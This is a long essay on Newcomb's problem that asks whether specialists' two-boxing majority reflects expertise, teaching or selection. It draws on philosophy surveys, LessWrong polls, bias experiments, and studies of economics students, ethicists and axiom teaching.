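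Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, also studied what predicts philosophical views, but the survey's 19 PhilPapers questions did not include Newcomb's problem. In the larger of two samples (705 people), having or pursuing a philosophy PhD predicted views about politics and personal identity, but not about God or science, after controlling for personality and reasoning ability. But people without a PhD received the questions in plainer language, so wording could explain some of the differences that seem to come from training.

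### Newcomb's problem in the classroom

No published study appears to have asked the same students about Newcomb's problem before and after a course. There are only teachers' impressions and course materials, which show how the explanations might look in practice.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that students in one of his undergraduate classes were divided, but that few of the one-boxers reasoned as evidential decision theorists do. Instead, they argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put a million dollars in the opaque box. After some discussion, many agreed that the same reasoning supports taking one box even when both are transparent, where evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Schwarz gives no counts and does not say how many students changed their answers.

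Some of these students could become two-boxers just by noticing the timing. Schwarz agrees that advance notice would justify committing to one box, but in the standard version people hear about the problem only after the prediction has been made. A student who had been imagining advance notice could correct that mistake and choose two boxes without changing their view of rational choice.

Schwarz argues against another view students might hold, that being a one-boxer pays in general, even without advance notice. In his argument, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what a person would do in the original problem and then offers them a new pair of boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains a million dollars only if the person would have taken both boxes in the original. Everyone should take both boxes this time. People with a one-boxing disposition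 then leave with $1,000, and people with a two-boxing disposition leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that people cannot say which disposition pays better unless they know which demon they are more likely to meet.

A reader replied that real life resembles the original problem far more often, because people tend to offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy. Schwarz doubted the resemblance, since people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation. A student who changed her mind because of this exchange would have learned an argument, but her answer in a survey would look the same as that of a student who had corrected a mistake about timing or copied the teacher.

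Grades could give students another reason to conform, but at least one course seems to have avoided this. *Problem Set 2*, from MIT's spring 2013 course on paradox and infinity, first asks students to work out what evidential decision theory recommends, and those answers can be right or wrong. It then asks what they themselves think the right choice is, and this answer is graded entirely on their reasons. Students might still guess which answer the teacher prefers, but they can get full marks without giving it.

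The same problem set contains a question that could help distinguish students who understand the argument from those who are conforming. Each student imagines being arrested with a clone who has had a very similar upbringing and will very probably make the same decision. Whatever the clone does, the student will get a shorter sentence by accusing the clone, but both will do much better if both stay silent than if both accuse. Someone who accepts the causal argument for two-boxing should accuse the clone, because their choice has no effect on what the clone does. Students who learned in class to take both boxes but stay silent here have probably learned an answer to one puzzle rather than the argument behind it. The question would be more informative if students answered it before any discussion of clones.

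A small before-and-after study could detect enough conversion to explain the whole gap. In a class of 30 that divided like the undergraduates of 2009, about 16 would be one-boxers. If 44% of them switched, about seven would become two-boxers. If switching were equally likely in both directions, seven switches in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Detecting smaller effects would require more classes, as would comparing students of one-boxing and two-boxing teachers. That comparison matters because conformity should lead students of one-boxing teachers to take one box.

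### LessWrong

The nearest thing to a community with one-boxing teachers is LessWrong, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the results of the forum's 2012 survey:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 726 | 61.4% |
| Two boxes | 78 | 6.6% |
| Not sure | 53 | 4.5% |
| Did not understand the problem | 86 | 7.3% |
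| No answer | 240 | 20.3% |

Among readers who chose a side, 90% were one-boxers. According to the post, nearly everything written about decision theory on the forum had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Its author wondered whether arguments from academic two-boxers, or less social pressure to one-box, would shift opinion toward two-boxing.

Readers could also have been hedging between theories. The author tested this with a separate poll on confidence, in which 77% of respondents were at least 80% confident in one-boxing and a majority were at least 99% confident. This makes hedging less likely to be the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a person can be very confident that one-boxing is the sensible gamble while unsure about the theory.

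In the comments, readers gave several explanations for the majority. One credited Yudkowsky's forceful argument that rational people should end up winning. Another had seen the problem as a trick until they started thinking about AI systems that could simulate a person accurately. A third had found one-boxing obvious before reading Yudkowsky on the subject, and thought that most people who stayed on the forum already found its way of thinking natural. Other commenters suspected groupthink.

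The amount of selection or conversion needed depends on how LessWrong readers would have answered before they joined. If they had been divided like the 2009 undergraduates, one-boxers would have had to join and stay at about eight times the rate of two-boxers, or 79% of two-boxers would have had to switch. Veritasium's audience, two-thirds of whom chose one box, may be a better comparison for people who enjoy reading about science and puzzles. Starting from that split, one-boxers would have had to join and stay at about 4.7 times the rate of two-boxers, or 71% of two-boxers would have had to switch. Both estimates exceed the selection or conversion needed to explain the specialists' two-boxing majority in 2009.

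LessWrong users' general outlook does not seem to explain why they favour one box. Among philosophers, atheists and physicalists are somewhat more likely to take both boxes, and the same post notes that these views are popular on LessWrong. If people chose mainly because of such views, the forum should have favoured taking both.

The contrast also suggests that familiarity with the problem is not enough to produce two-boxers. LessWrong readers, many of whom had seen long discussions of it, favoured one box even more strongly than the general audiences did. However, they may have imagined, as Neal does, a predictor that simulates people. Readers who did so could have accepted causal decision theory and still chosen one box.

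Each community favours the answer that its own leading writers defend. Conformity would explain this pattern, but so would persuasion or self-selection. The two groups may be persuaded by different arguments, since specialists read Lewis and Joyce, while LessWrong readers learn to ask which decision procedure they would want a computer program to follow. People may also choose a forum or a specialism partly because they agree with what they find there.

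One commenter proposed separating these possibilities by finding people similar to LessWrong readers who had never read about the problem there. New members could be used if they answered before reading the posts. If nine in ten already chose one box, the forum would mainly be attracting one-boxers. If they split two to one, as Veritasium's audience did, most of the difference would have to arise after they joined, either because members changed their minds or because two-boxers left.

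## Whether the specialists' majority is evidence for two-boxing

Someone who has never studied decision theory might reasonably think of adopting the specialists' answer, just as they would normally accept a doctor's diagnosis. Even some committed one-boxers feel the pull of this. The author of *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* would take one box, but admits that several rules of thumb about expert opinion are a reason to think again. The argument for deferring to the specialists runs as follows:

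1. Specialists understand Newcomb's problem better than other people do.
2. People who understand a problem better are more likely to answer it correctly.
3. Most specialists take two boxes.
4. Two-boxing is therefore probably correct.

The surveys support the claim that most specialists favor two-boxing. Whether this majority is evidence for two-boxing depends on what specialists understand better than other people, and on whether that understanding leads to the right answer. The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the specialists reached their answers independently enough for their number to matter.

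### What specialists understand better

Specialists understand the details of the problem better than lay people do. They know that nobody can fool the predictor by switching at the last minute and that nothing the chooser does will change what is in the boxes. Some readers who wrote to *Scientific American* got one of these points wrong. In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene and colleagues suspect that many lay one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link. If that is why they take one box, correcting the mistake removes their reason for doing so, and the specialists' knowledge is directly relevant to which choice is right.

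Specialists' better understanding of the story counts only against one-boxers who have misunderstood it. About ten of the specialists in the 2020 survey took one box, and they presumably know the story as well as their colleagues. Even when both sides agree that the boxes' contents are fixed, they disagree about whether an act's being evidence of a good outcome is a reason to perform it, and knowing the story in more detail does not answer that question. Philosophers outside the specialism who know the problem are also split almost evenly, which would be odd if understanding the story were enough to settle the choice.

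### Expertise without feedback

Training improves judgement in some fields but not in others. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players outperform novices, while clinical psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters generally do not. The usual explanation, set out in Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, is that people in the fields where training helps find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly conclude in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities.

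Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, apply this research to philosophy. They consider three forms that philosophical expertise might take (better concepts, mastery of established theories and practical skill with imaginary cases) and find no good reason to think that any of them protects philosophers from the mistakes other people make. As Bach reports, they point out that experts in the successful fields practise on a vast number of cases with "clear verdicts swiftly realized", and they find nothing comparable in philosophical training.

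The philosopher Steve Clarke goes further and concludes that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions. He contrasts them with a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The nurse sees whether the patient has one and learns from the result, but nobody can check in this way what knowledge is or what is morally required.

Newcomb's problem ends with a sum of money, but the payouts would not show either side that it was wrong. Suppose an experimenter let people play a hundred rounds against a good predictor and opened every box afterwards. The one-boxers would usually leave richer, but everyone would also see that each of them had passed up $1,000. Both sides expect these results but disagree about which comparison measures success.

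The disagreement is especially clear in the version with two transparent boxes. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, while granting that most people who do so leave with $1,000 and that almost all who take one box leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the person, so they conclude from the same facts that taking one box is rational. Students trained in either view could apply its standard for years without seeing a result that showed it was mistaken.

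Bach objects that most of the evidence about feedback comes from tasks such as forecasting the economy or predicting who will violate parole. Philosophers who analyse knowledge do not make forecasts, so these findings may not apply to them. He adds that researchers often compared the experts with statistical formulas, which have no counterpart in philosophy, and that some kinds of expertise develop without much direct feedback.

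These replies weaken the case for distrusting philosophers, but they are not a reason to trust them on this question. Decision theorists receive reliable correction on some matters; for instance, a colleague can find an error in a proof or show that a theory gives inconsistent advice. That should make them good at working out what CDT and EDT recommend, but it is much less clear that it makes them good at telling which theory is right.

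### Tests of philosophers' judgement

Experimenters have also tested whether irrelevant details sway philosophers. None of these experiments used Newcomb's problem, but they used cases many philosophers know well. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of two trolley cases affected philosophers' answers, as it did other people's. In one case, a person saves five people by diverting a trolley towards one other person, and in the other, they save five by pushing someone into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts morally equal if they read the pushing case first.

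Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that familiar cases are a poor test of expertise. Philosophers who have taught the trolley problem for years can be expected to report the opinion they already hold, even if it was a bad one to begin with. The order effect is therefore surprising whether or not philosophers have any special skill. Some participants may not have known the cases, and others may have answered carelessly or picked a side only because the survey made them. These explanations would not count against philosophers' considered judgements. Their opinions may also change from one occasion to the next without their noticing, which would be more worrying. Rini recommends testing the same philosophers at different times and asking how settled they believe their views to be.

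*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) addressed part of this criticism. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and asked them whether they were familiar with the cases, considered themselves experts and had held a stable opinion beforehand. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before each question and told them to consider other ways of describing the case.

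In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read instead that 600 people would die under the first programme, an equivalent outcome. The table combines the results with those for a similar story about a nuclear accident. It covers the first scenario each person saw.

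| Wording | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Other academics who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many will be saved | 32% | 43% |
| How many will die | 79% | 83% |

The change of wording moved the philosophers by 47 points and the other academics by 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The order of the trolley cases also affected the answers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally bad or good when the diverting case came first, and 56% did so when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists may not be more sensitive to order than their colleagues, but they showed no sign of being less sensitive. None of reflection, familiarity, claimed expertise or a stable prior opinion detectably reduced the effects.

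The result for people with stable opinions makes Rini's more charitable explanations less plausible. It doesn't rule them out, because the subgroups were fairly small, the cases were again familiar, and nobody answered on two occasions. Specialists' answers to Newcomb's problem might also depend on how it is presented, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

A person whose answers shift in this way can still know more than a novice. Bach mentions chess masters who abandon the correct move after seeing an unrelated problem, though nobody doubts that they understand chess strategy better than beginners. So the experiments count against the idea that philosophical training makes people immune to irrelevant influences, but they don't show that philosophers' majority views are wrong. However, two-boxers have no record comparable to the games that prove chess masters' superiority.

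### Elga's *Newcomb University*

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, a one-act play, imagines a place where expertise in decision theory seems to do people harm. Professor Causey, a causal theorist, keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and receiving shocks. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether they will touch it, and irrevocably selects one of two programs:

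| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Do not touch | A worse shock | Nothing |
| Touch | An ordinary shock | A pleasant melody |

Touching the outlet is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey touches it. The predictions are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody. Cats learn to stay away, and students who have not yet taken Causey's advanced course mostly walk past unharmed. Ms. Neutra, a potential donor, observes that only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked.

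This is the "why ain'cha rich?" objection applied to expertise, since a visitor who judged the professor by results would copy the cats. Elga lists several replies for the causal theorist. Causey only ever had a choice between two shocks, and he took the milder one. He might benefit from becoming someone who leaves the outlets alone, or from finding another job, but his failure to do so is no objection to causal decision theory. Readers may also be picturing ordinary outlets, which Causey avoids when he knows they are ordinary.

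Opponents can answer that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch one usually get a shock and people who don't usually don't, which is also true of Causey's outlets. A causal theorist would say that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because the touch causes the shock. Causey's outlets are therefore no more neutral a test of the two theories than Newcomb's boxes.

The play is just as critical of evidential theorists. Professor Evidentia wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible. The week before, a device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra at their meeting. It gave Neutra 20 shocks if it expected Evidentia to refrain, and none otherwise. Shocking Neutra now is strong evidence that Neutra will have had one shock in total instead of 20, so Evidentia reaches for a stun gun. Neutra remembers what happened and tries to tell her. Evidentia covers her ears,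 because either answer would convince her that the shock was pointless. She would then refrain, and the device would have predicted that and given Neutra the 20 shocks.

Evidential theorists also reply that if Evidentia could sense in herself whatever the device had detected, she would learn nothing more about the previous week from her choice, and EDT would recommend leaving Neutra alone.

Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. They reply that their situations have the same structure, so she needs a decision theory that condemns them both, and almost no decision theorist holds such a theory. Elga agrees that the structure is the same but does not conclude that both theories are wrong. He suspects that incidental details mislead people's intuitions in at least one of the cases, perhaps because readers doubt that the devices work as described. He thinks a full defence of either theory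 must explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

Before deferring to specialists who take two boxes, it is reasonable to ask them why one-boxers are wrong. One suggestion is that lay one-boxers mistake correlation for causation, but this does not explain why some specialists take one box. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* attributes a narrower intuition, that it matters whether the predictor is perfect or merely very good, to a well-documented cognitive illusion. If that is right, people who would take one box with a perfect predictor and two with a nearly perfect one should change one of those answers, however much training they have had.

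### The argument from popular opinion

One-boxers could appeal to a majority of their own. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reconstructs the argument as follows. Most people take one box, and doing so reveals an intuition in favour of EDT. If most people share an intuition about how to choose, that is a reason to accept a theory that agrees with it. So there is a reason to accept EDT.

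The evidence that most non-specialists one-box is weak, since two-thirds of the participants in the second game-show experiment took both boxes. One-boxing is also a poor sign that someone accepts EDT, since few of the one-boxers in Schwarz's class reasoned as evidential theorists do.

It is also doubtful that a common intuition is a good guide to rational choice, because psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in many kinds of decision. Nozick was more sympathetic to intuitions and thought that a single theory should make room for both causal and evidential ones. *how to not do decision theory backwards*, a LessWrong post, denies that intuitions about what to do in particular cases directly justify any decision theory. It adds that treating them as justification seems to imply that there is no fact about which theory is correct, because people's intuitions differ. If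 this criticism is sound, it also applies to specialists' intuitions, though not to their arguments.

The popular majority is no better evidence than the specialists' majority, because a poll of 30,000 people does not correct a misreading that most of them share.

### How much weight 45 answers can bear

In the 2020 survey, about 35 specialists chose two boxes and about 10 chose one. Suppose each had a 55% chance of being right and reached an answer independently. Each answer for two-boxing multiplies the odds that two-boxing is correct by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22, and each answer for one-boxing divides them by the same amount. The surplus of 25 two-boxers multiplies the odds by 1.22 to the power of 25, which is about 150. Someone who began undecided should end up more than 99% confident in two-boxing.

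Now suppose that the 45 specialists had nine teachers between them, seven two-boxers and two one-boxers, and that each teacher passed an answer on to five students who never questioned it. There are then only nine independent opinions, with two-boxers ahead by five, and the odds in favor of two-boxing rise by a factor of just 2.7.

| Assumption about the specialists | Odds that two-boxing is correct, starting from even | Confidence in two-boxing |
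|---|---|---|
| 45 independent opinions, each 55% likely to be right | 150 to 1 | 99% |
| Nine independent opinions, each 55% likely to be right | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Any number of opinions, each 50% likely to be right | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 45 independent opinions, each 45% likely to be right | 1 to 150 | Under 1% |

The last row would apply if the field tended to attract or produce people with the wrong answer. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but full independence is unrealistic. Specialists read the same papers by Nozick, Lewis and Joyce, and they argue with one another. According to *Forming Impressions*, a series of blog posts on expertise, much of philosophy consists of philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions. This may well improve their opinions, but it also makes those opinions less independent. The Warsaw study is another reason for caution,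 because the students' answers changed most clearly on cases their teachers had covered thoroughly.

Selection is also a problem for treating the majority as evidence. Theists are as large a majority among specialists in the philosophy of religion as two-boxers are among decision theorists. Philosophers who doubt that the theist majority is evidence for theism can point out that religious belief probably draws people to the subject. Fewer people probably come to decision theory with firm convictions about Newcomb's problem, so selection may matter less there, but no one has measured it.

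The same calculation gives an absurd result for LessWrong's 2012 survey, in which one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by 648. If each respondent had only a 51% chance of being right and decided independently, the odds in favour of one-boxing would exceed 100 billion to one. But the respondents' judgments were not independent, because hundreds of them had read the same essays. Specialists have a better claim to know the subject, but their shared reading creates the same problem.

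The specialists' majority is therefore modest evidence for two-boxing, and it is most useful to people who cannot assess the arguments. People who can assess them should give the majority less weight. The specialists have published their reasons, so counting both those reasons and the number of specialists who accept them risks counting the same evidence twice.

Even someone who deferred completely to the specialists might not take both boxes. If she adopted their split as her own credences in CDT and EDT, and weighed the theories by MacAskill's rule, she would still take one box at the usual stakes.

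## Whether instruction changes conduct

A student can agree with the specialists who favour taking both boxes and still take only the opaque box when offered real money. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a course in decision theory changes what people choose in Newcomb's problem. But researchers have paid untrained people to play versions of the problem, and others have measured both teaching and behaviour in economics, ethics and choices between gambles.

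### Newcomb's problem for real money

In 1992, Shafir and Tversky had 40 participants spend most of a 40-minute session playing Prisoner's Dilemma games for points that counted towards a small cash payment. At the end, participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 points or nothing. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one. They also said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxing was worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5. Most participants one-boxed.

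Neal thinks the participants believed in this fictitious program, so their choices still show how people act when they trust a predictor. A more serious problem is that only about a dollar was at stake, which gave people little reason to think hard or to care mainly about the money.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran much larger experiments, with $1 in the visible box and $3 or nothing in the other. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, without saying how accurate it was. They told the rest that a random device had determined the contents.

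| Experiment | What participants thought filled the second box | People | One box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | A program with a strong record | 40 | 65% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study | An AI prediction | 100 | 41% |
| The same study | A random wheel | 100 | 26% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study | An AI prediction | About 150 | 45% |
| The same study | An AI prediction, after a chat with the AI | About 150 | 42% |
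| The same study | A random generator | About 300 | 15% |

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives a reason to leave the dollar behind when a random device fills the box, yet 15% to 26% of people did. Some may have misread the rules or enjoyed the gamble. The polls on Newcomb's problem did not include a version with a randomly filled box, so nobody knows how many of their one-boxers would also have taken one box if a coin toss had decided its contents.

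The AI prediction raised the share of one-boxers by 15 points in the first study and by nearly 30 in the second. Naito and Shirado interpret this as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but the size of the prizes makes that hard to judge. With prizes of $1 and $3, evidential decision theory recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI would match their choice 62 or 63 times in 100. At 62.5% accuracy, an evidential theorist should take both boxes, for an expected payoff of about $2.13 compared with $1.88 for one.

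One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, though some individuals will have trusted it more than average. A few one-boxers said they were trying to outwit the AI, which they expected to predict that they would be cautious and take both boxes. If it did predict that, the box they took was empty.

In a further study, Naito and Shirado tested learning from experience by having 201 people play five rounds and see the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing in this group fell to 31% by the last round. For the other half, the AI always predicted one-boxing, so one-boxers received $3 each time but could have had $4 by taking both boxes. The share of one-boxers in this group stayed about the same.

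After people chose, Naito and Shirado asked them which option was more rational. This allows a direct comparison of people's judgments with their choices, but the main results don't show how often the two differed. None of these experiments compared people trained in decision theory with people who weren't.

Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) came closer to building a real predictor in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*. They recorded how participants moved a computer mouse while the task was explained, and correctly predicted 73% of the choices before people made them. How impressive that is depends on how evenly the choices were split, because if 73% of people chose the more popular option, always guessing that option would have been equally accurate.

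### Economics students and cooperation

Researchers have studied a similar question about economics since at least 1981. Economics courses often model people as pursuing their own interests, and students might learn to behave that way. Conversable Economist's *Does economics make you a bad person* (2014) distinguishes three possibilities. Studying economics may make people more selfish. It may only make them more willing to admit to selfishness, or to act selfishly in classroom games, without changing what they do elsewhere. Or economics may attract people who were already more selfish.

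In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published an experiment in which people divided tokens between a private account and a public fund. *How Learning Economics Makes You Antisocial* (Etzioni, 2016) explains that everyone did well if everyone contributed to the fund, but a player did even better by holding back while the others contributed. Economics graduate students put about 20% of their tokens into the fund, and other participants put in about 49%. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* reports that when the researchers asked about fairness, over a third of the economists refused to answer or gave unintelligible replies.

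The economists clearly behaved differently, but they were at the start of graduate school and the experiment measured their behavior only once, so it could not show whether their earlier courses had changed them.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan, in *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation?*, reported in 1993 that economics majors defected in about 60% of their Prisoner's Dilemma games for money, compared with about 39% for other students. Because this difference could exist before students take any courses, they also asked students at the beginning and end of a semester what they would do in imaginary situations, such as finding a lost envelope with $100 in it. Students whose economics teacher stressed self-interest shifted towards less honest answers more than astronomy students did. This is some evidence of a teaching effect, but only on what students predicted they would do.

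Records of real donations point more towards selection. Quartz describes a study of over 28,000 students in Switzerland, who could give money to help students in need. Among economics students, 62% gave at least once, compared with 69% of the others. Before their first lectures, 71% of new economics students gave, compared with 75% of other new students, so more than half of the seven-point gap seems to have existed before any teaching. The rest could come from the courses, or from differences in who stayed at university and for how long.

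Girardi, Mamunuru, Halliday and Bowles tried to separate the two causes. They observe, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024), that far fewer papers have tested for a causal effect of studying economics than have compared economists with other people. Their own study, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), examined semester-long courses in intermediate microeconomics and measured how far students departed from self-interest and what they expected of others.

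In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi reports that intermediate economics courses had no significant effect on students' preferences or policy views. The sample came from four courses at one university, so the study could have missed a small effect. Students on an intermediate course have also usually taken an introductory one, where they would first have met the model of the self-interested person. Still, if economics teaching steadily made people more selfish, a semester of it should probably have had some measurable effect.

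### Ethicists, students and meat

Ethics provides a clearer test of whether people act on what they come to believe, because ethicists often argue that people should do things they would rather not do. In 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight topics, including voting, charity and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records of the respondents' behavior.

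Ethicists' opinions on meat were much stricter than other professors', but their dinners were not very different:

| Group | Thought it bad to eat mammals regularly | Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's study did not behave clearly better than both comparison groups on any of the eight matters. If decision theorists resemble them, a specialist's published defence of two-boxing would be a poor guide to what that specialist would do. But Schwitzgebel and Rust did not assign people to study ethics, so the comparison could hide an effect of studying it if people with worse habits take up ethics and then improve.

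Schwitzgebel removed this difficulty in a later experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, had a 50-minute discussion and could also watch a video. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

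The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, it fell to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the others. A single reading and an hour's discussion changed what students bought as well as what they said, at least for some weeks.

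This study is the best evidence that a philosophy class can change conduct. Students made the purchases during their ordinary day, so they had little reason to think a teacher was watching. Purchases changed by seven points and opinions by 14, but the first figure counts meals and the second counts people, so conduct did not necessarily change half as much as opinion. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer could not tell which part of the teaching caused the change. Some students may have followed the argument, while others may have reacted to the video or to their classmates' opinions.

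### Teaching people the rules of rational choice

Experiments on gambling are closer to the subject matter of decision theory. They concern axioms, the general rules that a theory requires all of a person's choices to obey. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended, is that people should ignore any part of a gamble that is the same whichever option they take.

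The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break this principle. In the first, a person can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the options are an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by Savage's principle anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Allais thought it was reasonable to switch.

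Savage at first made the choices that his principle forbids, then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices. People who broke the principle then read Savage's argument against their choices, people who obeyed it read Allais's, and both groups chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, so the experiment measured what people said they would choose.

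Economists repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's case. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 then broke it, nearly all in the way that Allais defended.

A short argument therefore seems able to change paid choices in either direction, and whether someone switches to one-boxing or two-boxing might depend on which argument they read. Some participants might also have switched without reading anything, because people often answer differently when they face the same gamble twice. A control group that chose twice without reading an argument would have shown how common this was.

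According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tested whether people break such rules deliberately or by mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, considered six standard rules. One was that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect their winnings. They let the standard rules determine the choice about 85% of the time. They did so only about 10% of the time for rules that reversed the standard ones, so most participants were not just agreeing to any rule they were shown.

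Participants then chose among gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke mistakes. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not. If endorsement guided conduct, the first figure should be lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The most popular rule was a form of dominance, which tells people to prefer a gamble that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize. Ninety per cent of participants endorsed it, and 85% of those people broke it at least once.

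Nielsen and Rehbeck next showed people each conflict between a rule and their own choices, and let them change either one, both or neither. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. People often acted on a rule they already accepted once someone showed them that it applied.

This suggests that decision theory students can accept the dominance argument without learning to apply it. A former student would probably recognise Newcomb's problem when it involves two boxes and a predictor, but she might not notice that an employer's forecast of her behaviour, or a choice between gambles, calls for the same reasoning.

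### How far the comparison with Newcomb's problem goes

The studies measured different things, and most of them followed people for a very short time.

| Study | Stated view | Conduct | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Ames | Many economists had no clear view of fairness | Economists contributed less | One session |
| Frank and colleagues, games | No measure of change | Economics majors defected more | One session |
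| Frank and colleagues, questionnaires | Less honest answers after one course | No measure | One semester |
| Swiss donations | No measure | Economics students gave less, mostly from the start | Several years of students |
| Girardi and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change in experimental measures | One semester |
| Schwitzgebel and Rust | Ethicists were stricter | Little difference | One survey |
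| Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer | Moved | Moved | Some weeks |
| Slovic and Tversky | Hypothetical choices moved little overall | No measure | One session |
| The paid repetition | No separate measure | Many people switched, in both directions | One session |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Sometimes moved | Often moved once people saw the conflict | About an hour |

None of these studies required people to act as a student who accepts the dominance argument must act when the predictor is good, which is to take both boxes while expecting to end up in the poorer group.

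Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma rests on the same dominance argument as two-boxing. But a stranger's decision usually has little connection with one's own, so an economics student who defects can expect to end up with more money. Cooperation also benefits someone else, while the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind benefits nobody. Economists who defect more may just be less generous, which would be weak evidence of how they would choose in Newcomb's problem.

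The students who bought less meat did give something up because of an argument, which makes their case more like Newcomb's problem. But they gave up little at each meal and could think of the sacrifice as doing some good, whereas two-boxers don't think they are sacrificing anything.

The axiom experiments are closest in content to training in decision theory, but obeying the axioms in them seldom leaves people worse off. Someone who learns to prefer the dominant gamble will win more on average, and can see that she does. In Newcomb's problem the dominant choice goes with smaller winnings, so success with lotteries is weak evidence that people would take both boxes when they expect the opaque one to be empty. Since one class changed what students ate, it would be surprising if years of study had no effect on specialists' choices in Newcomb's problem. But we can't estimate the size of that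 effect from these studies.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment needs random assignment, a reliable predictor and prizes large enough to matter to participants. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three short courses. A committed two-boxer would teach the dominance argument in the causal course, while an equally persuasive one-boxer would teach the case for one box in the evidential course. The third course would explain the boxes and all four outcomes without arguing for either choice. Comparing the third course with the causal course would separate the effect of the dominance argument from the effect of understanding the problem.

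The main difficulty in staging Newcomb's problem is the predictor. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) proposes an experiment and describes it as easy to carry out. One suggestion is to detect a decision in the brain about 0.4 seconds before the person becomes aware of it. Neal objects that this leaves people less than half a second to think between the prediction and the choice.

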